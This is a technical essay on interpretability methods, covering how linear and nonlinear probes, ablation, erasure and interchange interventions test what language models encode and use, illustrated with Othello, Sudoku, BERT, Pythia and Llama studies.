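If the network stores m and t on separate axes, no weighted sum of the two separates black from white. A linear probe for black would need a positive weight on m when one player is to move and a negative weight when the other is. An MLP probe can separate the colours because it can combine m and t nonlinearly. The linear probe can still recognise empty squares, so its overall accuracy may beat chance and be mistaken for evidence of a weak representation of the board.

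The MLP probes showed that the board was decodable, but the researchers wrongly inferred from the linear probes' failure that the network's own code was nonlinear. They had only trained the linear probes to predict the wrong variable. Before trying an MLP, it is therefore worth considering which quantities would be convenient for the network's task and using those as labels for a linear probe. Each new label is another attempt, so a researcher who tries many needs fresh test data for the final one.

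### Sudoku: cells, rows and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow applied this idea to Sudoku, where each digit must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. They trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions written out step by step, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then trained linear probes on the activations just after the clues, with three kinds of label.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
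|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | 0.8 |
| Whether a digit is still possible in a cell | 729 | 1.0 |
| Whether a digit occurs in a row, column or box | 243 | 1.0 |

The last two figures are for exact matches, where all the probes for a cell, or for a row, column or box, had to be correct at once.

The first kind of label is the obvious one for a grid, and its score of 0.8 could have suggested a partly nonlinear code. The other two show a linear code for different quantities. Let r, c and b be 1 if a digit already occurs in a cell's row, column and box. The digit is still possible in the cell if

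r + c + b < 0.5

This is a linear rule. But the digit may occur in all three places without being in that cell, so r, c and b don't determine what the cell contains.

The probes' directions support this explanation. If the direction for "this digit is possible in this cell" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, column and box, then the directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share one of these and 2/3 when they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and almost 0 for cells that share nothing.

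They also overwrote the row, column and box directions as if the digit had already been placed. This changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases, so these directions affect its output.

The accuracy of the row, column and box probes fell towards zero as the grid filled up, but their AUROC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0, so the probes there still ranked the examples perfectly. Accuracy fell because their thresholds had been set on emptier grids. The right fix was therefore to reset the thresholds rather than use a more flexible probe.

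### Which nonlinear probes are reasonable?

If a linear probe isn't enough, an MLP is only one of many alternatives. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (May 2026) tries to narrow the choice with an argument from symmetry. Suppose two models give exactly the same output scores for every input. Under standard assumptions, their final-layer vectors h and h′ can differ only by an invertible affine map:

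h′ = Ah + b

Two models may behave identically even though the axes of one's activations, h′, are stretched, rotated, mixed or shifted versions of the axes of the other's, h. Any probe on one model should then have an equivalent probe of the same kind on the other. Linear probes meet this requirement, because a weighted sum of h plus a constant is also a weighted sum of h′ plus a constant. A probe that may multiply only certain pairs of coordinates does not, because changing the axes can turn one product into a mixture of many, including products the probe can't use.

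The paper also requires the probes to be shallow, meaning that they form a finite-dimensional linear space. It proves that, apart from the trivial family that always outputs zero, the only families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of two coordinates, which is enough to compute the XOR, since the XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

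A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million coefficients. The paper therefore uses a compact form, which in its smallest version is

f(h) = α(v₁ · h + b₁)(v₂ · h + b₂) + w · h + b₃

One nonlinear probe reads two directions, multiplies the results and adds the output of a linear probe. On a task about agreement between tokens, it raised AUROC over linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points across several sizes of Pythia. One would expect the product to help on this task if the probe has to detect whether two properties match.

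The theorem rules out MLPs because they fail its shallowness requirement: adding two MLPs with 10 hidden units each can produce a function that needs 20. MLPs of a given size do meet the symmetry requirement, since their first layer can absorb any affine change of the axes. The proof that equivalent models differ by an affine map also covers only the final layer. In practice, an L2 penalty makes even a linear probe depend on the axes, because a coordinate with twice the scale needs only half the weight. Standardising removes differences in scale but not mixing between axes.

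The argument is still a good reason to try a degree-2 probe before a large MLP. If the degree-2 probe achieves most of the MLP's accuracy gain over a linear probe, its two directions show which quantities it multiplies. In the Othello case, those might have been m and t.

### Reading the gap between two probes

Jiang compared linear probes with MLPs that have 256 hidden units, using layers where the property had become readable:

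| Task | Network | Layer | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 4 | 99.79% | 99.96% |
| Parity | Transformer | 4 | 99.93% | 99.95% |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 2 | 99.94% | 100.00% |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 1 | 99.21% | 99.96% |

The largest gap is 0.75 points, and Jiang concludes that the linear probes aren't missing much nonlinear structure at these layers. This is right about how readable the information is, since a linear probe already classifies nearly every case correctly. But the scores are so close to the ceiling that a large gap was impossible. In the last row, the MLP removes about 95% of the linear probe's errors, so a nonlinear probe does help with the few remaining cases.

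On bracket depth in Mamba's first layer, the MLP led by 6.05 points, with a standard deviation of 2.11 over four trained networks. Jiang takes this as a sign of a partly nonlinear code that later layers turn into a linear one. This may be so, but the MLP could also be finishing the calculation itself. Suppose the first layer stores the position t and the share s of brackets so far that were opening ones. The depth is then

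st − (1 − s)t = t(2s − 1)

This is a product, which an MLP can approximate but a linear probe can't. In that case the network would have stored two quantities needed to compute the depth, but would not yet have computed the depth itself.

In the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, an MLP with 128 hidden units raised AUROC by an average of 0.037 over the linear probe, but their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly linear. Results from a probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers also support this conclusion. It lost slightly less AUROC than logistic regression when the writing style changed, and scored 0.070 higher on clinical notes.

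However, the small gain is only weak evidence against nonlinear structure. The MLP had just 800 training examples, some of them held out for early stopping, so it may have missed structure that a larger dataset would reveal. It also used the layer where the linear probe did best. And overlapping intervals don't show that two probes are equal, as Mishra and colleagues note. Both probes were tested on the same facts, so resampling those facts and computing the difference in AUROC each time would be a more sensitive comparison.

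A gap near zero can also mean that the activations contain little information about the label for either probe to use. Hai and Li distinguish two reasons for a low linear score. The first is that the activations for two classes may lie on a curved surface. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between them, which can be much shorter than the distance along the surface. For example, opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the circle. A nonlinear probe can partly compensate for this. The second reason is that only a few of the inputs may carry any information about the label, which limits the accuracy of every probe, however flexible.

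When there is a clear gap between the probes, training both on an untrained network helps explain it. Suppose the linear probe scores 0.80 and the MLP 0.90 on the trained network. If they score 0.60 and 0.70 on the untrained one, the MLP has the same lead there, so its extra 10 points probably come from computation in the probe rather than from anything the network learned. If both score 0.60 on the untrained network, training has made something available that only the MLP can extract. This could be a nonlinear code for the property or a linear code for the variables that determine it, as in Othello. Relabelling or a degree-2 probe may show which.

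## Testing whether the network uses what the probe decodes

To claim that a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the property's encoding and correctly predict the effect on the output. The simplest change is to remove the direction that a linear probe reads. Let w be that direction, scaled to length 1, and h an activation vector. Ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The number h · w is how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts that much in the direction of w. With h = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h · w is 3, so h′ = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The probe's weighted sum is now 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, and the same edit makes it 0 for every other input. The researcher makes this edit while the network runs, lets the later layers continue from h′, and compares the network's accuracy on its task with and without the edit.

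Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy after the edit as evidence that the network uses the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the edit removed the property from the layer. Jiang checked whether it had and found that it hadn't.

### Refitting the probe after ablation

Suppose a label y is either +1 or −1 and a layer stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0), and ablating it gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations can read y from the second coordinate. What happens to the network depends on which copy its later layers read:

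| Later layers read | Network's accuracy after ablation | New probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | Chance | Perfect |
| The second coordinate | Unchanged | Perfect |

In the first case, the network fails even though y is still in the layer. In the second, the network seems not to use y, but it is using the other copy.

With two perfect copies, a probe with an L2 penalty weights both equally, so ablating its direction removes both. If the copies are noisy and the second has twice as much noise as the first, the best linear probe gives the second only a quarter of the first's weight, although the classes differ equally along both coordinates. Ablating the probe's direction then removes only part of the difference between the classes. With noise of standard deviation 1 and 2, for example, the original probe is right 87% of the time, and a probe refitted after the ablation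 is right 65% of the time.

In Jiang's networks, the refitted probes lost almost no accuracy. On bracket depth, probe accuracy at the transformers' first layer was 1.000 before and after the ablation. On parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988 at the last layer of the Mamba networks. Across 60 trained networks, 58 refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Accuracy also recovered after refitting when Jiang removed all K − 1 directions that the original K-class probe used.

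Ablating one direction reduced some networks' accuracy on bracket depth by close to a third, but reduced accuracy on parity and permutations by only 0% to 4.9%. An appendix lists larger drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for transformers, which conflict with these figures. Since the property was still decodable after both the large and the small drops, neither result shows whether the networks needed it. Refitting one probe after an ablation is enough to check whether the property is still decodable, so it is worth doing before interpreting the result.

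### Erasing until no linear probe works

If removing one direction isn't enough, the researcher can keep going:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Remove its direction from all of them.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance on held-out data.
4. Remove all the collected directions at once while the network runs, and measure its accuracy.
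5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

The first three steps are an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection. The random directions are needed because removing dozens of directions can damage a network whatever they encode. To compare tasks, Jiang reports the relative drop:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A relative drop of 1 means that the network's accuracy has fallen to chance, which is 0.50 on parity and 0.17 on permutations. The results below for both tasks are averages over four networks of each kind.

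| Task | Network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
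| Permutations | Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten rows, networks that had lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy from removing a single direction now lost between 78% and 98%. Removing random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%, so the networks depend on the directions that the probes found.

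It is less certain that the networks depend on the property itself, because the erasure was often incomplete. Jiang stopped after 100 of the 128 possible directions, and only three of the ten rows stayed below that limit: both Mamba-2 rows and Mamba on parity. The LSTMs on parity lost nearly all their accuracy, but a new probe could still decode parity 86% of the time. As in the two-coordinate problem, the network failed while the property was still there. The Mamba-2 rows are the clearest evidence of dependence, because the new probe was almost at chance and the networks also failed.

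One of the four Mamba networks trained on parity gave the opposite result. Erasure removed only 23 directions, and a new probe then scored 0.514, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the rest of the network could use. This kind of erasure guarantees only that linear probes fail, and Jiang cites work in which an erasure that blocked one nonlinear probe did not block another.

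On bracket depth, removal reached the limit of 100 directions for every kind of network. New probes still scored between 0.31 and 0.45, where chance is 0.09, and removing 100 random directions caused relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64. The comparison with random directions is more informative at 32 directions. For the transformers, the relative drop was 0.83 with the probes' directions and 0.04 with random ones. For the LSTMs it was 0.57 against 0.28, which is much weaker evidence that the network uses what the probes decode.

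Erasing the information a probe decodes is harder in larger networks. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and removed up to 256 directions from those activations. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, the relative drops in the models' performance were still 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. Ablating a single direction had reduced performance by 3.6% and 0.02%.

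The layer where a probe is most accurate may also not be the layer where ablating its direction does the most damage. On bracket depth, the probe on Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last of 24 layers (99.0%), but ablating its direction there reduced the model's performance by only 0.67%, compared with 46% at the twentieth layer. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can therefore lead a researcher to miss a large effect. The small effect at the last layer doesn't show that the model has stopped using bracket depth by then, because only a single direction was ablated.

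### Amnesic probing

The idea of testing use by erasure predates Jiang's study. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any erasure it was right about 94% of the time. All figures in this table except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
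|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily decode where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Erasing part of speech hurt it far more than removing random directions did. The first row is weak evidence, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves little information of any kind, and removing as many random dimensions was almost as harmful.

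Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much erasing it affected the output (p = 0.871). But they tested only six properties, so a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, since one clear case is enough to show that a decodable property can be unimportant for the output.

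That case is limited evidence because BERT could see the word it had to predict in these tests, whereas in training most of the words it predicts are hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy before erasure was 57.7%. Erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends by 1.5, more than three times the effect of erasing random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries to some extent when it has to guess a word from context. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may also use them.

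Erasure may also remove more than its target. Part of speech correlates with a word's position and meaning, for example, so a probe's directions may encode those too. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased property by attaching a vector identifying the correct label to each erased activation, then retrained the output stage. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing tag was enough to account for the damage. (Retraining with the extra vectors adds 3 or 4 points even without erasure.) For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had destroyed other information.

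A result like this applies to the layer, inputs and kind of edit that the researcher tested. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal. If editing a layer changes how often a model refuses, that supports a claim about the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit would work on new kinds of jailbreak.

### Swapping values between inputs

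Ablation and erasure leave a network with activations that it may never produce by itself, and the only prediction they test is that performance will get worse. An interchange intervention is more specific. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base's value along a direction v with the source's value:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

Suppose the base input is "The dogs near the gate" and the source input is "The dog near the gate". If a direction encodes the subject's number, replacing the base's activation along that direction with the source's should change the next verb from "are" to "is" and leave the rest of the output unchanged.

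A researcher can also replace an entire activation vector with the one from another input, called the source. Jiang did this at the second-to-last layer of Mamba-130M, at the position where the model gives its answer. On parity, the swap moved the score of the source's answer 97.5% of the way to its value on the source input. The vector at that layer and position therefore nearly determines the answer, but swapping all of it can't show which direction carries the parity.

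Interchanges along a chosen direction can still mislead. Jiang cites a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which such an edit changed the output as if a feature had changed, but did so through a normally dormant pathway.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

A probe may predict a property well even when its direction has no effect on the network. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how this happens for linear regression probes.

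Shift the activations and the target so that both average zero. Then describe each activation by its principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. Because they are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each direction can be worked out separately. For one direction, let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j and fⱼ its target. The probe's weight w on that direction minimises

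Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the L2 penalty. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

2 Σⱼ zⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + 2λw = 0

Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples n gives

w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = cov / (variance + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is the coordinate's. λ is 0 for ordinary least squares and positive for ridge regression.

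Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target still won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the typical weight is therefore

(σᵥσ_f/√n) / σᵥ² = σ_f / (σᵥ√n)

which grows without limit as σᵥ shrinks. The next table is an invented example with n = 8,000, σ_f = 1 and one direction that really does encode the target.

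| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the target | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Unrelated | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 11 | 0.000009 |

Without the penalty, the probe's direction is almost entirely noise and lies about 89 degrees from the direction that encodes the target. The probe still predicts well because each unrelated direction in the table changes the prediction by only about 0.011, the product of a weight of 11 and a coordinate that varies by 0.001. But an intervention moves the activations along the weight vector, so it mostly moves them in the directions where they normally vary least, which have the largest weights. With the penalty, the probe's direction is less than 2 degrees from the one that encodes the target.

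Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. They used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes on the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name in layer 8. They then swapped the activations' component along the probe's direction between pairs of people. If the model uses that direction, it should then predict the other person's birth decade. The intervention loss is the average squared error of that prediction, in decades.

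They compared ordinary least squares and ridge regression with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make the swaps succeed, regardless of how well that direction predicts birth years.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
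| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe has the lowest prediction error, but swapping along its direction gives the same loss as doing nothing. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction or the DAS direction roughly halves the loss, but a loss of 6.4 still corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 decades, so neither direction fully controls the model's answer.

Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored these probes on the same data, which favours least squares on prediction error. In a separate check with held-out prompts, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have identified the bad probe here.

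It would not have done so in their other experiment, on a small transformer that tracks the hidden state of a random process. There the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data (0.00043 against 0.0049), but interventions along its directions still had almost no effect. Over 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The full dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't be the cause. Emneby and colleagues leave open where the small covariance comes from, but dividing it by such a tiny variance inflates it in the same way.

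A heavier penalty isn't always better. As the penalty λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for two classes gives the difference between the class averages. On Llama, the intervention loss fell and then rose again as λ increased. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the λ with the lowest intervention loss. As with any tuned setting, the final intervention should then use new pairs of inputs, but theirs did not.

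Their theory covers regression on a continuous target. Most probes are logistic classifiers, for which Jiang describes a related problem. Dividing a probe's weights by each coordinate's standard deviation σⱼ to undo the standardising enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. Jiang therefore compares the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions, and doesn't interpret the ablation if the ratio is below 3. For Mamba-130M on parity, the ratio averaged 1.0, so the 0.02% drop from ablation was uninformative.

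### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

Some of what a probe reads may affect the output while the rest doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual statements incorrectly with "True" or "False", and the probe identified whether each statement was actually true.

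They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of features:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

This autoencoder has 16,384 features, few of which are active at a time. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the input. The probe's weighted sum is then roughly Σᵢ fᵢ(w · dᵢ), where w is the probe's weight vector, so a feature's alignment with the probe is the size of w · dᵢ. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by this alignment and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

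Subtracting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and subtracting 54 flipped 27%. Subtracting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and subtracting random features flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False". The order was the same on held-out statements, but the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

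A further comparison removed 16 features at a time, or the whole probe direction, and averaged over five runs:

| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Shared features | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features the model is most sensitive to | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

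Removing the probe's direction had a substantial effect, although the study's title suggests that the model doesn't use what the probe reads. The attempt to find the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. The features in the second row came from a better way of using the probe, a procedure that also took into account how active each feature was and did not use the model's answers.

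Removing the shared features mostly changed answers from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 flips in a sample of 800 statements), and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so these features do not simply control lying. The effect also depends on how many features are removed. It peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and dropped to 10% with 126. These results come from one layer of one model.

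Some low-variance directions do matter, so the least-squares probe results don't generalise to all of them. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. In one of them, Chameleon-7B, they averaged the input embeddings of text tokens and of image tokens, and removed the direction between the two averages from the model's activations. That direction accounted for only 0.14% of the variance in the activations, but removing it lowered accuracy at following written navigation instructions on a grid by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. Testing a second task that shouldn't suffer, as they did, is a good way to check that removing a direction hasn't damaged the model generally.

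In another model, BAGEL, a probe on a similar direction had an accuracy of 0.73, but removing the direction didn't hurt spatial tasks more than logical ones. Removing up to 32 directions didn't selectively hurt spatial tasks either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this part of the model mixes spatial information with what it needs for other tasks, so their edits can't isolate it.

### Flexible maps can make any intervention succeed

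Interventions don't settle the dispute over how flexible a probe should be. A network may encode a variable nonlinearly, in which case swapping along a straight direction will miss it. The natural remedy is to swap in other coordinates. The researcher trains an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, and performs the swap in three steps:

1. Compute φ(h) for the base and the source.
2. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
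3. Apply φ⁻¹ to get back an activation vector, and let the network continue from it.

To score the map, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network and makes the same swap in one of the algorithm's variables. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. DAS uses a linear map for φ, but the method does not require one.

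Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
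- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Since the activations identify the input, φ can act as a lookup table that finds the input, computes the value of the algorithm's variable and writes it into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation vector that produces the answer the algorithm would give. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to carry out the last step. A similar argument showed that an unrestricted probe can decode any property of the input.

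The first four conditions seem at least approximately realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost always keep their inputs distinct if one ignores rounding. The fifth condition wasn't necessary in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task.

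The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be encoded. Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to detect when both or neither of two input pairs contained equal inputs. With linear maps, interchange accuracy was much lower at the third layer than at the first, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer.

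Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. It shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The learned maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. They did work on unseen sentences in the ordinary test sets, and Sutter and colleagues say the reason needs further study. One likely explanation is that names were repeated across the training and test sets. If so, the remedy is to keep each name in either the training set or the test set, but not both, as with words or topics that a probe might memorise.

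Restricting φ to linear maps helps too. On the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map had almost perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, and even before training began. The linear map's accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues take this as a reason to favour linear maps but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. In some cases even the linear map's interchange accuracy was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map itself may have learned part of the task. A researcher who trains any alignment map should therefore train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and report both accuracies.

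## Two published claims checked step by step

To judge a published probing claim, a reader needs to work out which of these checks the researchers ran and what the missing ones could change. The two claims below are both about language models, and one holds up fairly well while the other is much more doubtful.

### A model that asks instead of answering

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared how six language models respond to requests, then examined the activations of one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jalal-Kamali claims that one direction in this model's activations both predicts and controls whether it answers a request or asks a question back.

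The probing part uses 100 short requests, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away". The other five models judged Llama's responses, and each response received the most frequent label. For 42 responses that label was "derail", which covers responses that ask for clarification, go off task or otherwise don't clearly comply or refuse. The other 58 were substantive answers.

This label could have been unreliable for two reasons. The judges agreed only moderately on these requests (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, over all six models and all labels), and the responses came from a hosted version of Llama, while the activations came from the published weights. But when Jalal-Kamali generated 50 responses from the published weights, 48 got the same label as before, so neither problem seems serious for Llama.

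Jalal-Kamali saved the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, at every fourth layer. Each vector has 8,192 numbers and there were only 100 vectors, so a linear probe could fit any labels. The scores therefore come from five-fold cross-validation, with a further round inside each training set to choose the strength of the L2 penalty. The last column rescales balanced accuracy so that chance is 0:

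| Network | Layer | Balanced accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 20 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama 70B | best layer | 0.866 | 0.73 |
| Llama 1B | deepest layer probed | 0.72 | 0.44 |

On the large model, the score stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

To test whether luck explained the result, Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran the whole procedure. From layer 16 onward, the real score beat all 200 shuffled ones, giving a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. That p-value treats each layer as a separate test. A Bonferroni correction for the 20 layers raises it to 0.10, so 200 shuffles are too few to establish the best layer's score this way. A better correction would record the highest score across layers for each shuffle. Still, the behaviour is decodable, as luck is a very implausible explanation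 for the score. For 100 independent examples, 0.866 is about seven standard errors above chance, and cross-validation doesn't widen the spread nearly enough to change that conclusion.

### What the smaller model's score means

For the last row of the table, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict what the 70B model had done. The 1B model didn't produce those responses, so it can't have encoded the 70B model's decision, and the probe's normalised score of 0.44 must come from information in the requests themselves. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that some requests are more ambiguous than others and that any competent model represents this.

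A probe can therefore achieve about three-fifths of the large model's above-chance score (0.44 of 0.73) without access to the model whose behaviour it predicts. The remaining 0.29 could reflect something specific to the 70B model, such as a tendency to ask when a request lacks certain details. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that it could also arise because a larger model extracts more information from the same request.

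The size of the difference is also uncertain. If the two scores were independent and each probe were equally accurate on both classes, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.07 to 0.52. Cross-validation widens this interval, but a paired comparison could narrow it because both probes were tested on the same 100 requests.

A model of similar size that rarely asks for clarification would be a better comparison. If a probe on its activations predicted Llama's derails just as well, the whole score would probably come from information in the request. The study's data allow another test. Claude Opus 4.7 derailed on 60 of the same requests and Llama on 42, so on some requests only one of them derailed. On those, a probe that detects Llama's tendency to derail should predict Llama's behaviour and not Claude's.

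### Pushing and removing the direction

For the intervention, Jalal-Kamali averaged the layer-40 activations for derails and for other responses, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. The direction came from half of the requests. On the other half, Jalal-Kamali added it to the activations at every token while the model wrote, multiplied by a strength α:

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
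|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The typical activation vector at that layer has a length of about 12, so the strongest pushes are about as large as the activations. The experiment did not include a random direction for comparison. But general damage to the model would be unlikely to lower the rate with one sign and raise it with the other, and the responses at +12 were fluent requests for clarification.

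Jalal-Kamali then ablated the direction at all 80 layers, and repeated the experiment with the two halves of the data exchanged. These are the numbers of derails in 50 responses:

| Test half | No edit | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| The other half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Both drops are statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.000008). Removing the random direction changed the wording of most responses but hardly changed the number of derails. A random direction is a lenient control because activations may vary little along it. A difference of averages computed from shuffled labels would be stricter.

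The direction used in these experiments is the difference of averages, not the probe's own weight vector. Jalal-Kamali also computed a direction by ridge regression, which distinguished new requests about equally well. But the two halves of the data gave quite different ridge directions (a cosine similarity of 0.29, against 0.82 for the difference of averages), so using the difference of averages was sensible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that earlier work also favours differences of averages for steering a behaviour, and logistic regression for detecting it. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection, so layer 40 may not be where the effect is largest.

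The interventions are good evidence that the direction affects whether Llama asks or answers, but it is less clear what the direction encodes. It could be a decision to ask, or how ambiguous the request seems, which then leads the model to ask. Measuring the direction on ambiguous requests that Llama answers anyway would help to tell these apart.

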